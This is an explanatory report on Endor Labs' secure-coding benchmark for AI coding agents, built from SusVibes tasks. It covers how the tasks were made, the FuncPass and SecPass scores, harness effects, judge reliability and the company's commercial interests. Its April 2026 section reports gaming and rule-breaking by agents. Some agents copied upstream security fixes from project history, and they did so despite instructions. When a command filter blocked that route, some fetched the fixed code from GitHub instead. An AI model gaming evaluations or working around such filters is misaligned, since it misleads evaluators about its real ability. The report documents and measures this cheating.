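# Endor Labs' secure-coding test of Claude Code with Fable 5.2

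## What Endor Labs tested and what it reported

Endor Labs, which sells software-security tools, runs a public test of how well AI coding agents write secure code. On 16 November 2026 it published the result for Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, running Anthropic's newest model, Fable 5.2. *Claude Code with Fable 5.2 scores 36.9% SecPass and 64.8% FuncPass* reports that the agent produced working code on 64.8% of the tasks (FuncPass). On 36.9% of the tasks, the code also passed a set of security tests hidden from the agent (SecPass). The previous version, Fable 5.1, has the same SecPass score, but the new run cost 72% less and the median task took 1.9 minutes, down from 7.2. Endor Labs removed 63 solutions from the score because the model had reproduced the published fix from its training data.

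### Code that works and code that is safe

A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets someone do something its developers meant to prevent, such as reading private data or running commands on another person's machine. One task in the test comes from Home Assistant, an open-source program for controlling the devices in a house. *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026), an earlier Endor Labs report on the same test, describes the flaw. Home Assistant made its error log, which could contain sensitive data, available at a web address. Other parts of the interface checked that a visitor had logged in, but the log used a static route, which lets the web server send a file directly, and this skipped the login check. Anyone on the same network could read the whole log.

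A developer running an ordinary test of this code would request the log, receive it, and move on. Functional tests check that a program works when people use it as intended. A vulnerability usually appears only when someone uses the program in an unintended way, and a test suite catches it only if the suite's author anticipated that use.

A flaw can be as small as two steps in the wrong order. Another task comes from html-sanitizer, a library that strips dangerous markup out of web text. This includes script tags, which can make the browser of anyone who opens a page run an attacker's code. The library removed these tags first and then converted unusual characters to their plain equivalents. An attacker could therefore write a script tag in full-width characters, typographic variants that do not count as markup. The library would leave the text in place, and the conversion would then turn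 it into a working tag. The fix is to convert the characters before removing tags. Both orders give the same output on ordinary text, so testing with ordinary text does not reveal the flaw.

Compagna (2026) introduced the test in an April post, *Is AI Coding Safe?*, which also suggests why models would be worse at security than at function. Broken code leads to a failed test or a complaint, which training can use as a signal, but vulnerable code that works produces no signal until someone exploits it. This explanation is based on how developers train models, not on an experiment, but it fits the April scores, in which the best combination of agent and model reached a SecPass of only 17.3%. The November score of 36.9% suggests that whatever holds models back on security is not permanent.

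A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number identifies one published vulnerability, and a CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) number identifies a type of weakness. The Home Assistant log flaw is CVE-2018-21019, of type CWE-200, the exposure of information. The html-sanitizer flaw is CVE-2024-34078, of type CWE-79, usually known as cross-site scripting. The benchmark's 200 tasks cover 77 CWE types, which gives a rough idea of its breadth. A vulnerability with a CVE number is public, and in an open-source project the fix is normally public too, so a model's training data may include the fix. Endor Labs wants to test whether an agent can work out a secure solution, so it gives no credit for a remembered one.

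### Agents, harnesses and the two scores

A language model by itself only takes in and produces text. To work on a software project, it needs a harness, a program that shows it the project's files, makes the edits it writes, runs the tests it calls for and returns the results. The harness and model together form a coding agent. Claude Code is Anthropic's harness, Codex is OpenAI's, and Cursor is a separate product that runs models from several companies.

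On the Home Assistant task, Claude Code with Fable 5.1 spent 38 turns reading the interface code, the login check, the static-file handler and the tests before making its first edit on the 39th. It then compared the program's behaviour before and after the change, wrote a temporary test and removed it. According to Compagna, the task took 33 tool uses and 3.3 minutes, and cost $1.66.

The choice of harness can change the result a lot. In June 2026, Endor Labs' leaderboard page, *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*, listed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 84.9% FuncPass in Cursor and 62.6% in Codex. SecPass differed far less, at 24.0% in Cursor and 22.4% in Codex. In Endor Labs' tests, Fable 5, the first model in Anthropic's Fable line, scored 12.8 points higher on FuncPass and 10 points higher on SecPass in Cursor than in Claude Code. Endor Labs therefore scores each combination of harness and model.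 The November figures are for Fable 5.2 in Claude Code, and the same model might do noticeably better or worse in Cursor.

In each task, the agent gets a description of a feature, the functional tests, and a real Python project with that feature removed. It has one attempt to reimplement the feature. The agent isn't told that the missing code was once part of a security fix, only that it should follow good security practice.

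FuncPass and SecPass are both percentages of all the tasks that Endor Labs scores, and a solution has to work before it can count as secure. In the November run, about 37 of every 100 tasks ended with code that worked and passed the security tests, and another 28 ended with code that worked but failed them. The other 35 counted toward neither score, either because the code did not work or because Endor Labs had ruled the solution out as recalled. A SecPass of 36.9% therefore does not mean that 63% of the code was vulnerable. Among the working solutions that counted, 57% were secure (36.9 divided by 64.8).

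*Agent Security League* (Compagna, 2026), the white paper on the method, advises assuming an uncertainty of two to three points on any score, after results varied somewhat across ten runs on a sample of 20 tasks. A single run can therefore support little more than the conclusion that Fable 5.2 is level with Fable 5.1.

### Fable 5.2

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026, a week before the Endor Labs post. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) states that the two are the same underlying model. They differ in their safeguards. Fable has strict ones for cybersecurity and biology, and Anthropic offers it to all users. Organisations with a legitimate need in either field can apply for Mythos.

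The safeguards include classifiers, which automatically screen users' requests. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that they block penetration testing (trying to break into a system to find its weak points), exploit writing and most biology research. When the classifiers block a cybersecurity request, an older Anthropic model, Opus 4.8, answers instead of Fable. This could affect the results of a security test, since part of a session might come from a different model. The effect is probably small here because the tasks ask for ordinary features, which are very different from exploits, and Fable 5.2 had about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks than Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's early testing, which included Claude Code.

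Anthropic presents Fable 5.2 as a large step forward in coding. Its product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, lists scores for the model on two coding benchmarks: 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0, up from 32.4% for Fable 5.1, and 69.9% on FrontierSWE v2, up from 56.3%. The security figures on that page are for Mythos. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of the 1,829 already public vulnerabilities in Anthropic's CVE Rediscovery benchmark, up from 78.3% for Mythos 5.1.

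The same underlying model can find nine in ten known vulnerabilities but writes secure code on fewer than four tasks in ten, partly because these are different jobs. A model hunting for vulnerabilities has been given that as its task, while a model rebuilding a feature has to recognize the security risk with no hint beyond a general request for good practice. Endor Labs made much the same distinction when it tested Fable 5, saying that Anthropic's headline security evaluations mostly measured progress in attack, while Endor Labs' own test measured whether a model writes safe code. The two rates also come from different sets of vulnerabilities tested under different rules, so the exact size of the gap isn't meaningful.

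### Endor Labs and its interest in the result

Endor Labs was founded in 2021 and is based in Palo Alto, California. Sacra's *Endor Labs*, a company profile, estimates its annual recurring revenue at $15 million at the end of 2025, from subscriptions sold to corporate security teams. Its products scan code for vulnerabilities, check the open-source packages a project relies on, and control what coding agents may do. The leaderboard page advertises one of these products, AURI, which the company calls "the security harness your coding agent is missing".

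Endor Labs gains when buyers believe that AI-written code is unsafe, and its staff use the test results to make that case. In *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less*, Haynes (2026) estimated from the September run with Fable 5.1 that generating one verified secure fix cost about $10. He estimated that the run also left roughly $7,800 worth of human review, because nobody can pick out the secure patches without reading all of them. The reasoning is sound as far as it goes, but it also supports buying an automated reviewer, which Endor Labs sells. In its own comparison of code scanners, the company reported that its scanner detected 64 of 106 types of weakness, while the runner-up, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, detected 36. Endor Labs therefore competes in that market with models that it grades on the leaderboard.

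Endor Labs also does business with AI companies. On 5 October 2026 it announced a partnership with SpaceXSI (short for SpaceX Super Intelligence) to secure the software that agents write on the Grok Build platform. On 12 November, four days before the Fable 5.2 post, it announced an integration with OpenAI's Daybreak Defense Factory, which helps security teams find and fix vulnerabilities. OpenAI competes with Anthropic, and its models appear on the same leaderboard. A second Sacra page, *Endor Labs prioritizes signal over coverage*, lists both OpenAI and Cursor as customers. If that is right, the makers of two of the harnesses Endor Labs ranks also pay it.

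Still, the published results do not obviously favour one developer. When the leaderboard opened on 15 April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in Codex led on security. Two days later, *Claude Opus 4.7 Sets New Records* (Haynes, 2026) announced that an Anthropic model had passed it. By the end of April, GPT-5.5 in Cursor led. Fable 5.1 took first place in September, and a few days later *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* (Compagna, 2026) reported that OpenAI's new model was close behind, with 34.1% SecPass. The November post, published in the same week as the OpenAI announcement, showed two Anthropic models tied for first place.

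That record is relevant to whether Endor Labs favours particular vendors, but not to its broader interest in making all AI-written code look bad. The better safeguard against that interest is that Endor Labs did not write the tasks. They come from SusVibes, a benchmark that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University made public in December 2025. The university's own study had already found the same weakness. Its best combination reached 12.5% SecPass, and more than 80% of the working solutions had vulnerabilities. Before testing anything new, Endor Labs repeated part of that study with the university's code. For Claude Code with an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, Compagna reports 44.0% FuncPass, the same as the university's figure, and 6.5% SecPass, compared with the university's 6.0%. Across the four combinations that Endor Labs repeated, the largest difference was six points, on FuncPass,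 which is within the range other researchers have found between repeated runs of the same agent.

Endor Labs added its own checks for copied and recalled solutions, which it describes in the white paper. The SusVibes researchers have also seen agents copy fixes in their own evaluations, so the problem is real. But the checks involve judgement, because software flags a suspicious solution and a language model then examines the evidence and decides whether it was copied or recalled. When Endor Labs tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the checks cleared every flagged solution, including one identical to the fix that the project's own developers had published. Clearing that one may have been correct, since a short fix sometimes has only one natural form, but another examiner could have decided differently.

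Scores have also changed after publication. The GPT-5.4 run that led the board in April with 17.3% was listed at 21.8% in Endor Labs' June listing. Claude Opus 4.7, which Haynes had credited with breaking 20%, was listed at 18.4% at best, so by the later figures it had not set a record. The November result depends heavily on these rulings, which removed 63 solutions, and an outsider would need the agent's session logs to check them.

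## December 2025: coding tasks made from past security fixes

Endor Labs takes its tasks from SusVibes, a benchmark first built to test vibe coding, in which someone describes a program to an agent and accepts the result with little review. Most earlier security tests of AI-written code asked a model for a single function or file. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, wanted tasks inside large existing projects, involving features that are easy to get wrong, and found them in the history of open-source software. In each task, the agent rebuilds a feature that human programmers first wrote with a vulnerability and later fixed.

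### From a security fix to a task

A commit is a saved set of changes to a project's code. Zhao and colleagues started from two existing collections with more than 20,000 commits that fixed vulnerabilities. They kept only commits that also changed the project's tests and came from projects that run on Python 3.7 or later, which left about 450.

A developer who fixes a vulnerability often adds a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new code, to catch the flaw if it returns. SusVibes uses these added tests as its hidden security tests, and the tests that the project had before the fix as its functional tests. Tasks have an average of 69 functional tests and 3.7 security tests.

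Next, the researchers remove the feature from the project. They start from the version just before the fix, which still contains the vulnerable code, so that nothing from the fix leaks into the task. An agent deletes every line that the fix would change, along with the surrounding function or class. A second agent reads the deleted code and writes a request for it in the style of the problem reports that users post on GitHub, the site that hosts these projects. The request describes how the software behaves now and how it should behave, without mentioning the flaw or hinting at the implementation.

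A request based on vulnerable code might leave out something the secure version needs, which would make the task unfair. A third agent therefore checks each line of the fixed version against the request. A line passes if the request states or reasonably implies a requirement for it, so the security requirement can stay unstated. If a line goes beyond the request, the process starts again with a larger deletion.

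Each task also needs a container, a packaged software environment in which the project's tests run the same way on any computer. An agent builds it, following the project's own installation files where they exist. Finally, the researchers run the tests on three versions of the project and keep the task only if the results match this table:

| Version of the project | Functional tests | Security tests |
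|---|---|---|
| Feature deleted | Fail | Fail |
| Vulnerable code, before the fix | Pass | Fail |
| Fixed code | Pass | Pass |

The middle row shows that the old code worked and that the security tests can detect its flaw. About 420 candidates reached this stage, and 200 passed.

Those 200 tasks come from 108 projects, including the web framework Django and the machine-learning library TensorFlow. The average project has about 160,000 lines of code. The target patch, the full set of changes that restores the feature in its secure form, averages 186 changed lines by Compagna's count and 172 by the researchers' own. Only about 30 of those lines belong to the security fix, so a small part of the code the agent has to write determines whether the result is secure.

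### The Home Assistant error log as a task

The vulnerable code in the Home Assistant task (CVE-2018-21019) published the error log through a static route, which skips the login check. The project's developers fixed this by replacing the static route with a view, which is code that handles requests to one address. In Home Assistant, requests to a view go through the login check first.

Someone requesting this feature only has to ask for the error log to be available at that address. An agent can satisfy the request with a static route or a view, and the static route is the shorter solution.

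A functional test requests the log as a logged-in user would, so both solutions pass. To tell them apart, a security test has to request the log without a login and treat a refusal as correct. The static route returns the log anyway, while the view refuses.

Claude Code with Fable 5.1 concluded on its 24th turn that static paths skip the login check, so it wrote a view, which solved the task securely. Compagna shows that this view was not a copy of the upstream one. It stored the log's location when the program started, while the upstream view looks it up at each request. Both views pass a test of the server's behaviour.

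Zhao and colleagues describe several tasks on which agents wrote code with security flaws that didn't show in ordinary use. One involves aiohttp-session, a library that websites use to remember who has logged in. An agent running Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote code that stored a session's maximum age and read the time the session began, but never compared the two. The code worked correctly for visitors with recent sessions, but sessions never expired, so someone who had copied a login cookie months earlier could still use it.

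Another failure involved only timing. When an account has no usable password, the secure version of Django's password check runs a fake check so that the response takes about as long as usual. An agent with Claude Sonnet 4 returned the answer immediately instead. The answer was right, but an attacker could use the difference in response time to work out which usernames exist.

### FuncPass, SecPass and the first results

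Let N be the number of scored tasks, F the number of tasks on which the solution passes the functional tests, and S the number on which it passes both the functional and the security tests. Then:

FuncPass = F / N

SecPass = S / N

The SecPass scores in Compagna's white paper are fractions of all scored tasks, as are those of Zhao and colleagues, although the white paper describes SecPass as "computed over FuncPass successes". That description sounds like S / F, the secure share, which is the fraction of working solutions that are also secure.

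The December 2025 study used 200 tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest FuncPass, 61.0% (122 working solutions), in SWE-agent, an open-source harness. Only 21 of those solutions were also secure, which gives a SecPass of 10.5% and a secure share of 17%. The same model had the highest SecPass, 12.5%, in OpenHands, another open-source harness, where 25 of its 99 working solutions were secure.

The secure share can be misleading when two combinations solve different tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro in OpenHands had a FuncPass of only 21.5%, but 17 of its 43 working solutions (40%) were secure. It might have written safer code, or it might have solved only the easier tasks. To check, Zhao and colleagues compared models on just the tasks that all of them had solved. In a 2026 revision of the paper, which adds Gemini 3 Pro and drops 14 tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro's code was secure on 30.4% of these shared tasks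 and Claude Sonnet 4's on 18.3%, so at least part of Gemini 2.5 Pro's advantage came from writing safer code. Gemini 3 Pro solved far more tasks overall, but its code was secure on only 21.4% of the shared ones.

### Security reminders in the prompt

Every prompt in the study already contained a short reminder to follow good security practice. Zhao and colleagues also tried two stronger measures, using SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4. In one, they gave the agent a list of all the CWE types in the benchmark, and it had to pick the relevant ones before writing any code. In the other, they told the agent the correct CWE type.

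Some insecure solutions became secure, but other solutions stopped working, and FuncPass fell by about six points. The total number of secure solutions did not rise in the December version of the paper. The researchers suggest that an agent focusing on security pays less attention to the feature.

The results in the 2026 revision are slightly more favourable. SecPass rose from 11.8% to 14.5% when the agent picked the types itself, and to 15.1% when it was given the right type. On 186 tasks, these are gains of five and six solutions, or about three percentage points each, which is not much more than the two or three points of uncertainty that Compagna attaches to any score. FuncPass fell from 57.0% to 50.0% when the agent picked the types, and to 55.4% when it was given the right one.

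The agent was not good at predicting which types of risk a task involved. It picked 7.2 types per task on average, although most tasks have only one. Even so, its picks covered 67% of the correct types on tasks it solved securely, and 56% on tasks where its code worked but was insecure. Even when it knew the type, about 85% of tasks ended without a secure solution, so failure to recognise the kind of risk can explain only part of the low scores.

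### BaxBench and new services built from scratch

Models score much higher on BaxBench, another benchmark that tests function and security together. In each task, the model builds the backend of a web application, the part that runs on the server, from scratch, following a written description. Models implement each of the 28 descriptions in 14 programming frameworks, for a total of 392 tasks. Security experts wrote exploits, scripts that attack the running program and check whether the attack succeeds. The main score is the percentage of all tasks on which the program works and withstands the exploits, so it corresponds to SecPass.

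On 7 April 2026, the BaxBench leaderboard listed Claude Opus 4.5, with extended reasoning switched on, at 56.1%. In Endor Labs' SusVibes runs, the same model in Claude Code reached 10.1%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 does about as well on BaxBench as Opus 4.5. In *AutoBaxBuilder*, von Arx, Mündler and colleagues (2025) found that it produced secure, working code 60% of the time and working code 81% of the time. They left out one type of weakness, uncontrolled use of computing resources, because the tests for it were unreliable. These results are for models from 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

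Compagna attributes the difference to the kind of work. On BaxBench the model designs the whole program, whereas on SusVibes it has to understand an existing project and make its changes fit. The revised SusVibes results are consistent with this. Of the 22 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4 solved securely in SWE-agent, 20 had a target patch that changed only one file. Its FuncPass was 66.9% on single-file tasks and 30.3% on tasks that involved more than two files. This is only indirect support, because changes across several files may also be harder for other reasons, such as their length.

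Scores also depend on the choice of scenarios and exploits. Von Arx and colleagues built a system that uses language models to write new BaxBench-style tasks, and used it to create 40 more backends. On these, Claude Sonnet 4.5 still produced working code 83% of the time, but code that was both working and secure only 36% of the time. This second score was no higher than 36% even on the ten simplest backends, which each serve a single address. The model wrote these backends from scratch, so working in an existing project cannot be the only thing that makes secure coding hard.

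Hints about the type of weakness appear to help more on BaxBench than on SusVibes. Opus 4.5 gained 12.5 points on BaxBench, from 56.1% to 68.6%, when the prompt named the weaknesses to avoid, while Claude Sonnet 4 gained at most 3.3 points on SusVibes. These results come from different models, but a hint is probably easier to use in a new program than in an existing one, where the relevant check may be several files away.

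### What a pass or a failure can show

People wrote the vulnerable version of every feature in SusVibes, and the benchmark is built so that each of those versions fails the security tests. The original developers' code would therefore have a SecPass of zero, so the benchmark cannot show that agents write less secure code than people do. It also cannot show how often AI-written code is vulnerable in general, because it contains only features where someone has already made a security mistake.

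A pass means the solution avoided one known flaw. An agent could rebuild the Home Assistant error log with a proper login check, introduce a different vulnerability, and still pass.

An experiment on BaxBench suggests how much security tests can miss. Von Arx and colleagues had a language model write new exploits for the 28 original backends, then ran the old and new exploits on the same solutions. The new ones marked more than twice as many solutions as insecure. Many covered more forms of the same attack, and some targeted weaknesses that the experts' exploits did not cover. The researchers checked all 71 new exploits by hand and found only one unsound, so most of the additional flaws were probably real. SusVibes's security tests are narrower than BaxBench's because each set comes from the fix for a single flaw, so they are likely to miss at least as much.

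A solution can also fail the security test even though it blocks the attack. One task comes from Jinja, a library that generates web pages, where a flaw (CVE-2024-22195) let attackers use spaces to add extra attributes to a page. The test runs such an attack and expects an error message containing the words "Spaces are not allowed". Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a check that blocked the attack and covered more dangerous characters than the upstream fix. The solution failed because its error message said instead that the attribute name contained an invalid character.

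For the 2026 revision, Zhao and colleagues asked five software engineering experts to check all 200 tasks for this problem. The experts found that 6.5% of the security tests depended on how the original developers had written their fix. Another 44% tested the right property but might reject some less common secure solutions. They rewrote the tests where they could, which left 186 tasks in the revised benchmark. The 44% figure cannot be used to correct the published scores because it doesn't measure how many secure solutions actually failed.

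Endor Labs kept the original tests and excluded from its scores 21 tasks whose tests were too strict, including the Jinja one. This removed the clearest cases, but the experts had doubts about far more than 21 tests. Some of the code that failed on the remaining 179 tasks may therefore be secure in ways the original developers' tests did not allow for.

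## April 2026: a public leaderboard and the problem of copied fixes

Endor Labs opened its public leaderboard, the Agent Security League, on 15 April 2026. It had first repeated four of the nine combinations from the December study, using the university's code and the same versions of the agents, to check that its own set-up gave the same results as the university's. For three of them, Compagna reports FuncPass scores within three points of the originals. For the fourth, SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4, FuncPass fell from 61.0% to 55.0% and SecPass from 10.5% to 7.5%.

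Compagna attributes the differences mainly to chance, because an agent rarely takes the same path twice. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran several coding agents ten times each on the same 500 software problems, and an agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. A six-point gap between two single runs is at the top of that range, but chance is still a reasonable explanation because SusVibes has only 200 tasks, and scores vary more by chance when there are fewer tasks.

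### Scores that were too good

Endor Labs then tested newer models and added Cursor and Codex. Some of the scores were suspiciously high. Claude Opus 4.6 reached a SecPass of 45.5% in Claude Code and 64.0% in SWE-agent, while the best score in December had been 12.5%. In Cursor, the same model scored only 3.5%. Compagna looked for the reason in the agents' transcripts, which record each step.

Every SusVibes task came with the project's full version history, the record of its developers' saved changes. The university's researchers had kept the upstream fix out of the code and the request, but it was still in the history. The prompt told agents not to look there, but many did. In a task from requests-kerberos, a library that handles logins, an agent needed three commands to recover the four functions it was supposed to write.

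The most extreme case was SWE-agent with Opus 4.6, which copied 163 of its 200 solutions. When Endor Labs removed these, FuncPass fell from 77.0% to 12.5% and SecPass fell from 64.0% (128 solutions) to 1.5% (three solutions).

Compagna calls this a 42-fold distortion. That is the correct ratio between the two scores, but it overstates how much copying inflated the model's apparent ability, because the lower score counts every copied solution as a failure and the agent might have solved some of those tasks by itself. Of the 37 solutions it did not copy, 25 worked, and three of those (about 8% of the 37) were also secure. Those 37 tasks are not a random sample, but the same model later scored 8.4% in Claude Code under stricter rules. Copying therefore probably raised SecPass about eightfold.

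Endor Labs also checked the three submissions with the highest SecPass on the university's own public leaderboard, all of which used the OpenHands harness. Without the copied solutions, SecPass fell from 48.0% to 1.5% for Qwen3-Coder-Next, from 40.5% to 5.5% for GLM-5, and from 36.5% to 5.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The uncorrected scores made it look as if security had improved several times over since December.

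The same thing happens on tests unrelated to security. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) call it solution contamination, meaning that a model obtains information that improperly reveals the answer. They found it in at least 0.1% of attempts on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of software problems. But in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain found that Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the known fix in 63% of its successful attempts on a related benchmark, SWE-bench Pro.

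Jain works for Cursor, whose harness is on Endor Labs' leaderboard, but the study also reports a large drop for Cursor's own model. With the history and most of the web blocked, Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0% and Opus 4.8 from 87.1% to 73.0%. Opus 4.6 lost less than one point, yet it copied 163 SusVibes solutions in SWE-agent, so the amount of copying must depend heavily on the harness, the prompt and the tasks.

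### A cleaned workspace and stricter rules

Endor Labs' first countermeasure was to clean the workspace, the copy of the project that the agent works in. It removed past changes from each project's history, hid the links to the original, and added a filter to block commands that retrieve older versions.

Some agents then downloaded the fixed code from GitHub instead. In a task from Vyper, a programming language, Claude Code with Opus 4.6 fetched a later release of the file it was meant to complete, and its solution matched the upstream fix character for character. Opus 4.6 did this on four of the 200 tasks, while Cursor with Gemini 3.1 Pro did it on as many as 57.

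The university's prompt had mentioned the project's history in half a sentence. The new, stricter prompt forbids agents from reading that history, searching the web for the project's code or fixes, downloading another copy of the project, or recovering an existing fix in any other way. The last prohibition is broad enough to cover a model remembering the fix from its training, and this training recall became the main problem from June. The prompt also warns that an automatic check will mark copied solutions as failures.

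Explicit rules also make comparisons between models fairer. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* points out that if some models exploit an ambiguous rule more than others, the scores partly measure that tendency. According to Compagna, detected copying became negligible after Endor Labs changed the prompt.

Nine of the 13 runs on the first leaderboard were older than the new prompt. Compagna states that Endor Labs kept such runs only if it had seen no copying in them, but this does not quite fit the later figures. In the June audit *Recall, not reasoning*, Compagna (2026) counts 24 solutions that Claude Code with Opus 4.5 took from the history or the web. The listed run for that pairing dates from February. Its FuncPass fell only from 69.8% in April to 68.7% in June, so Endor Labs had probably removed most of those solutions by April and kept the rest of the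 run.

Telling an agent not to copy doesn't prevent it from copying. CAISI now runs its coding tests offline, and Jain deletes the history before the agent starts and lets it download only software packages. Zhao and colleagues also delete the history in their 2026 revision of SusVibes. Web access makes a test more realistic, since the agent can look up documentation as a programmer would, but the score then depends on catching agents that break the rules.

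### Signals of copying

Endor Labs looks for copied solutions after each run. Software raises a flag if it finds any of three signals:

- The transcript contains commands that read the project's history or fetch its code from the web.
- The text of the solution closely resembles the upstream fix.
- The solution passes the security test of an overly strict task.

A language model then checks each flagged solution for copying, using the transcript, the task description and the upstream fix. Endor Labs removes a solution only if the model confirms that the agent copied it. Copied solutions that aren't flagged are not checked and still receive credit.

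Similarity is the least certain of these signals, especially for short fixes. A transcript that shows the agent opening the fixed file is much stronger evidence, but an agent can also use what it found to write a fix that looks different. Checking both similarity and the transcript catches more copies than checking either alone.

### The 21 overly strict tasks

The Jinja task, whose security test rejected a secure solution over the wording of an error message, is one of 21 that Endor Labs considers overly strict. Endor Labs uses this strictness to detect copied fixes. An honest agent is unlikely to choose the same wording as Jinja's developers, so an agent that does has probably seen their fix. But "Spaces are not allowed" is short and describes the problem, so an agent could also guess it. A pass therefore leads to an inspection rather than automatic removal.

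The traps are best at detecting widespread copying. An agent that copies 163 of 200 solutions, spread evenly over the tasks, will copy about 17 of the 21 traps. An agent that copies only four has roughly a one-in-three chance of copying any trap, so detecting rare copying depends more on the transcript or the similarity check.

Endor Labs excludes the traps from FuncPass and SecPass, so both are percentages of 179 tasks. If the traps counted as ordinary tasks, an honest agent could hardly score above 89.5% on SecPass, however good it was, while one that copied could earn credit on all 200. Excluding the traps has little effect on low scores. Qwen3-Coder-Next's three remaining secure solutions are 1.7% of 179 tasks and would be 1.5% of 200.

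The remaining tasks are about as hard as before, judging by the average target patch, which went from 186 changed lines to 189. Coverage shrank slightly, from 108 projects to 101 and from 77 CWE types to 72. Most of the lost types involve command injection or code injection, in which an attacker gets a program to run instructions they chose. The leaderboard therefore tests those weaknesses less thoroughly than the full benchmark does.

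### What a model acting as judge can get wrong

The judge can miss a copied solution, which makes the score too high, or wrongly flag a solution as copied, which makes the score too low. Compagna gives no error rate for Endor Labs' judge, but other researchers have tested language models in similar roles.

A model judging whether a run involved cheating can go wrong because it has too little evidence. In *BenchShield* (2026), the judge saw only the task description, the transcript and the test outcome. It missed 65% of the runs with cheating and flagged 62.5% of those without, which is worse than guessing. Endor Labs' judge should do better because it can also compare the solution with the upstream fix. CAISI found that its reviewing models became much more reliable when they could see the intended solution.

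Judges also tend to believe the agent's account of its own work. In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026), models relied too heavily on that account when deciding whether a run was harmless. They might therefore miss a copied fix that the agent describes as its own reasoning.

Asking a second model helps less than one might expect, because two models can agree and both be wrong. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), two model judges agreed with each other on 93.6% of runs, but each matched the human verdict in only 19 of the 25 cases that people had also labelled. That check was too small and targeted to give a reliable accuracy figure.

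Even a single judge may give different verdicts on identical material. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) distinguishes this random variation from systematic bias, sensitivity to the wording of the instructions, and disagreement between judges. CAISI combines the verdicts of several models to reduce the effect of occasional errors, whereas Compagna describes a single inspection.

Endor Labs' judge confirmed 334 of the 354 flagged solutions (94%) in the three submissions from the university's leaderboard. Most of these agents had read the fix in the project's history, so the transcript contained the evidence and the judge's task was easy. The 94% rate is therefore weak evidence of how well the judge would handle a solution that merely resembles the upstream fix.

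### The first leaderboard

The league opened with 13 combinations. The table shows six of them with their original scores, some of which Endor Labs later revised. The last column gives the secure share.

| Combination | FuncPass | SecPass | Secure share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 62.6% | 17.3% | 28% |
| Cursor with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.7% | 13.4% | 18% |
| Cursor with GPT-5.3 | 48.0% | 12.8% | 27% |
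| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.8% | 10.1% | 14% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 | 81.0% | 8.4% | 10% |
| Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.4% | 7.8% | 9% |

Cursor with Opus 4.6 had the highest FuncPass, 23 points above the best result in the December study, but only 14 of its 151 working solutions were secure. Codex with GPT-5.4 had the highest SecPass; 31 of its 112 working solutions were secure. Across all 13 combinations, the median FuncPass was 48.0% and the median SecPass was 7.8%.

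In the launch post, Compagna writes that about 83% of the code from the best agents contains vulnerabilities. That figure counts non-working code as vulnerable. Of the working solutions from Codex with GPT-5.4, 72% failed the security tests.

At least one combination produced working code on 162 of the 179 tasks, and at least one produced secure code on 59, or 33%. Different combinations often produced secure code on different tasks. For 22 of the 59, only one combination did so, and in eight of those cases it was Codex with GPT-5.4. Only four tasks had just one combination that produced working code.

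Some weaknesses were much easier to avoid than others. The best combinations solved half the tasks involving search patterns that an attacker can make extremely slow. Compagna explains that the usual fix is mechanical, such as replacing the unsafe pattern. Injection flaws, where untrusted input changes what a program does, were the largest group, with 70 tasks. The average SecPass on them was 5.9%, surprisingly low for such a well-known kind of flaw. No combination solved any task about sensitive information in log files.

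### Ten runs on 20 tasks

Each score on the leaderboard comes from a single run. Endor Labs resumes an attempt up to five times if an outside problem, such as a network failure or a spending limit, interrupts it. Repeating whole runs would be expensive. At the white paper's prices, 200 tasks cost about $212 for Codex with GPT-5.4 and $2,620 for SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4.

Endor Labs ran one combination ten times on 20 tasks to estimate how much luck affects a single run. It chose tasks that the agent had solved before, tasks that only other agents had solved, and borderline ones. FuncPass ranged from 85% to 100%, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of about four points. SecPass ranged from 25% to 35%, with a standard deviation of about 3.4 points. Based on these results, Compagna advises allowing at least two to three points of uncertainty.

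The advice is lower than the measured variation because luck averages out over more tasks. If tasks vary independently, the standard deviation shrinks with the square root of their number. For the 179 scored tasks this gives:

FuncPass: 4 × √(20/179) ≈ 1.3 points

SecPass: 3.4 × √(20/179) ≈ 1.1 points

About 95% of runs should fall within two standard deviations of the average, or 2.7 points for FuncPass and 2.3 for SecPass. That agrees with Compagna's figure, provided the 20 tasks are typical of the rest. Other agents may vary more. Bjarnason and colleagues measured standard deviations of up to 1.8 points on 500 tasks, equivalent to about three points on 179, so the "at least" in the advice matters. The range accounts for chance differences between runs but not for mistakes by the judge.

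Fourteen of the 20 tasks gave the same result every time. The other six were borderline, and a single run on those could be quite misleading. Three tasks that had looked unsolvable after one run passed the functional tests 53% of the time on average, and two that had counted as securely solved passed the security tests in only 60% of runs. Some of the 22 security tasks that only one combination solved may therefore have been solved by luck, and the same agents may solve some of the 120 that no combination solved securely if they try again.

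Luck also matters when comparing two combinations, because both scores vary. If each is uncertain by two to three points, the difference between them is uncertain by about three to four. Two days after the launch, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 22.9% SecPass in Cursor and 20.1% in Claude Code, and Haynes concluded that chance probably explained the gap. In the first leaderboard, Codex with GPT-5.4 led Cursor with Gemini 3.1 Pro by 3.9 points, or seven tasks, so even that ranking might have been different in a second run.

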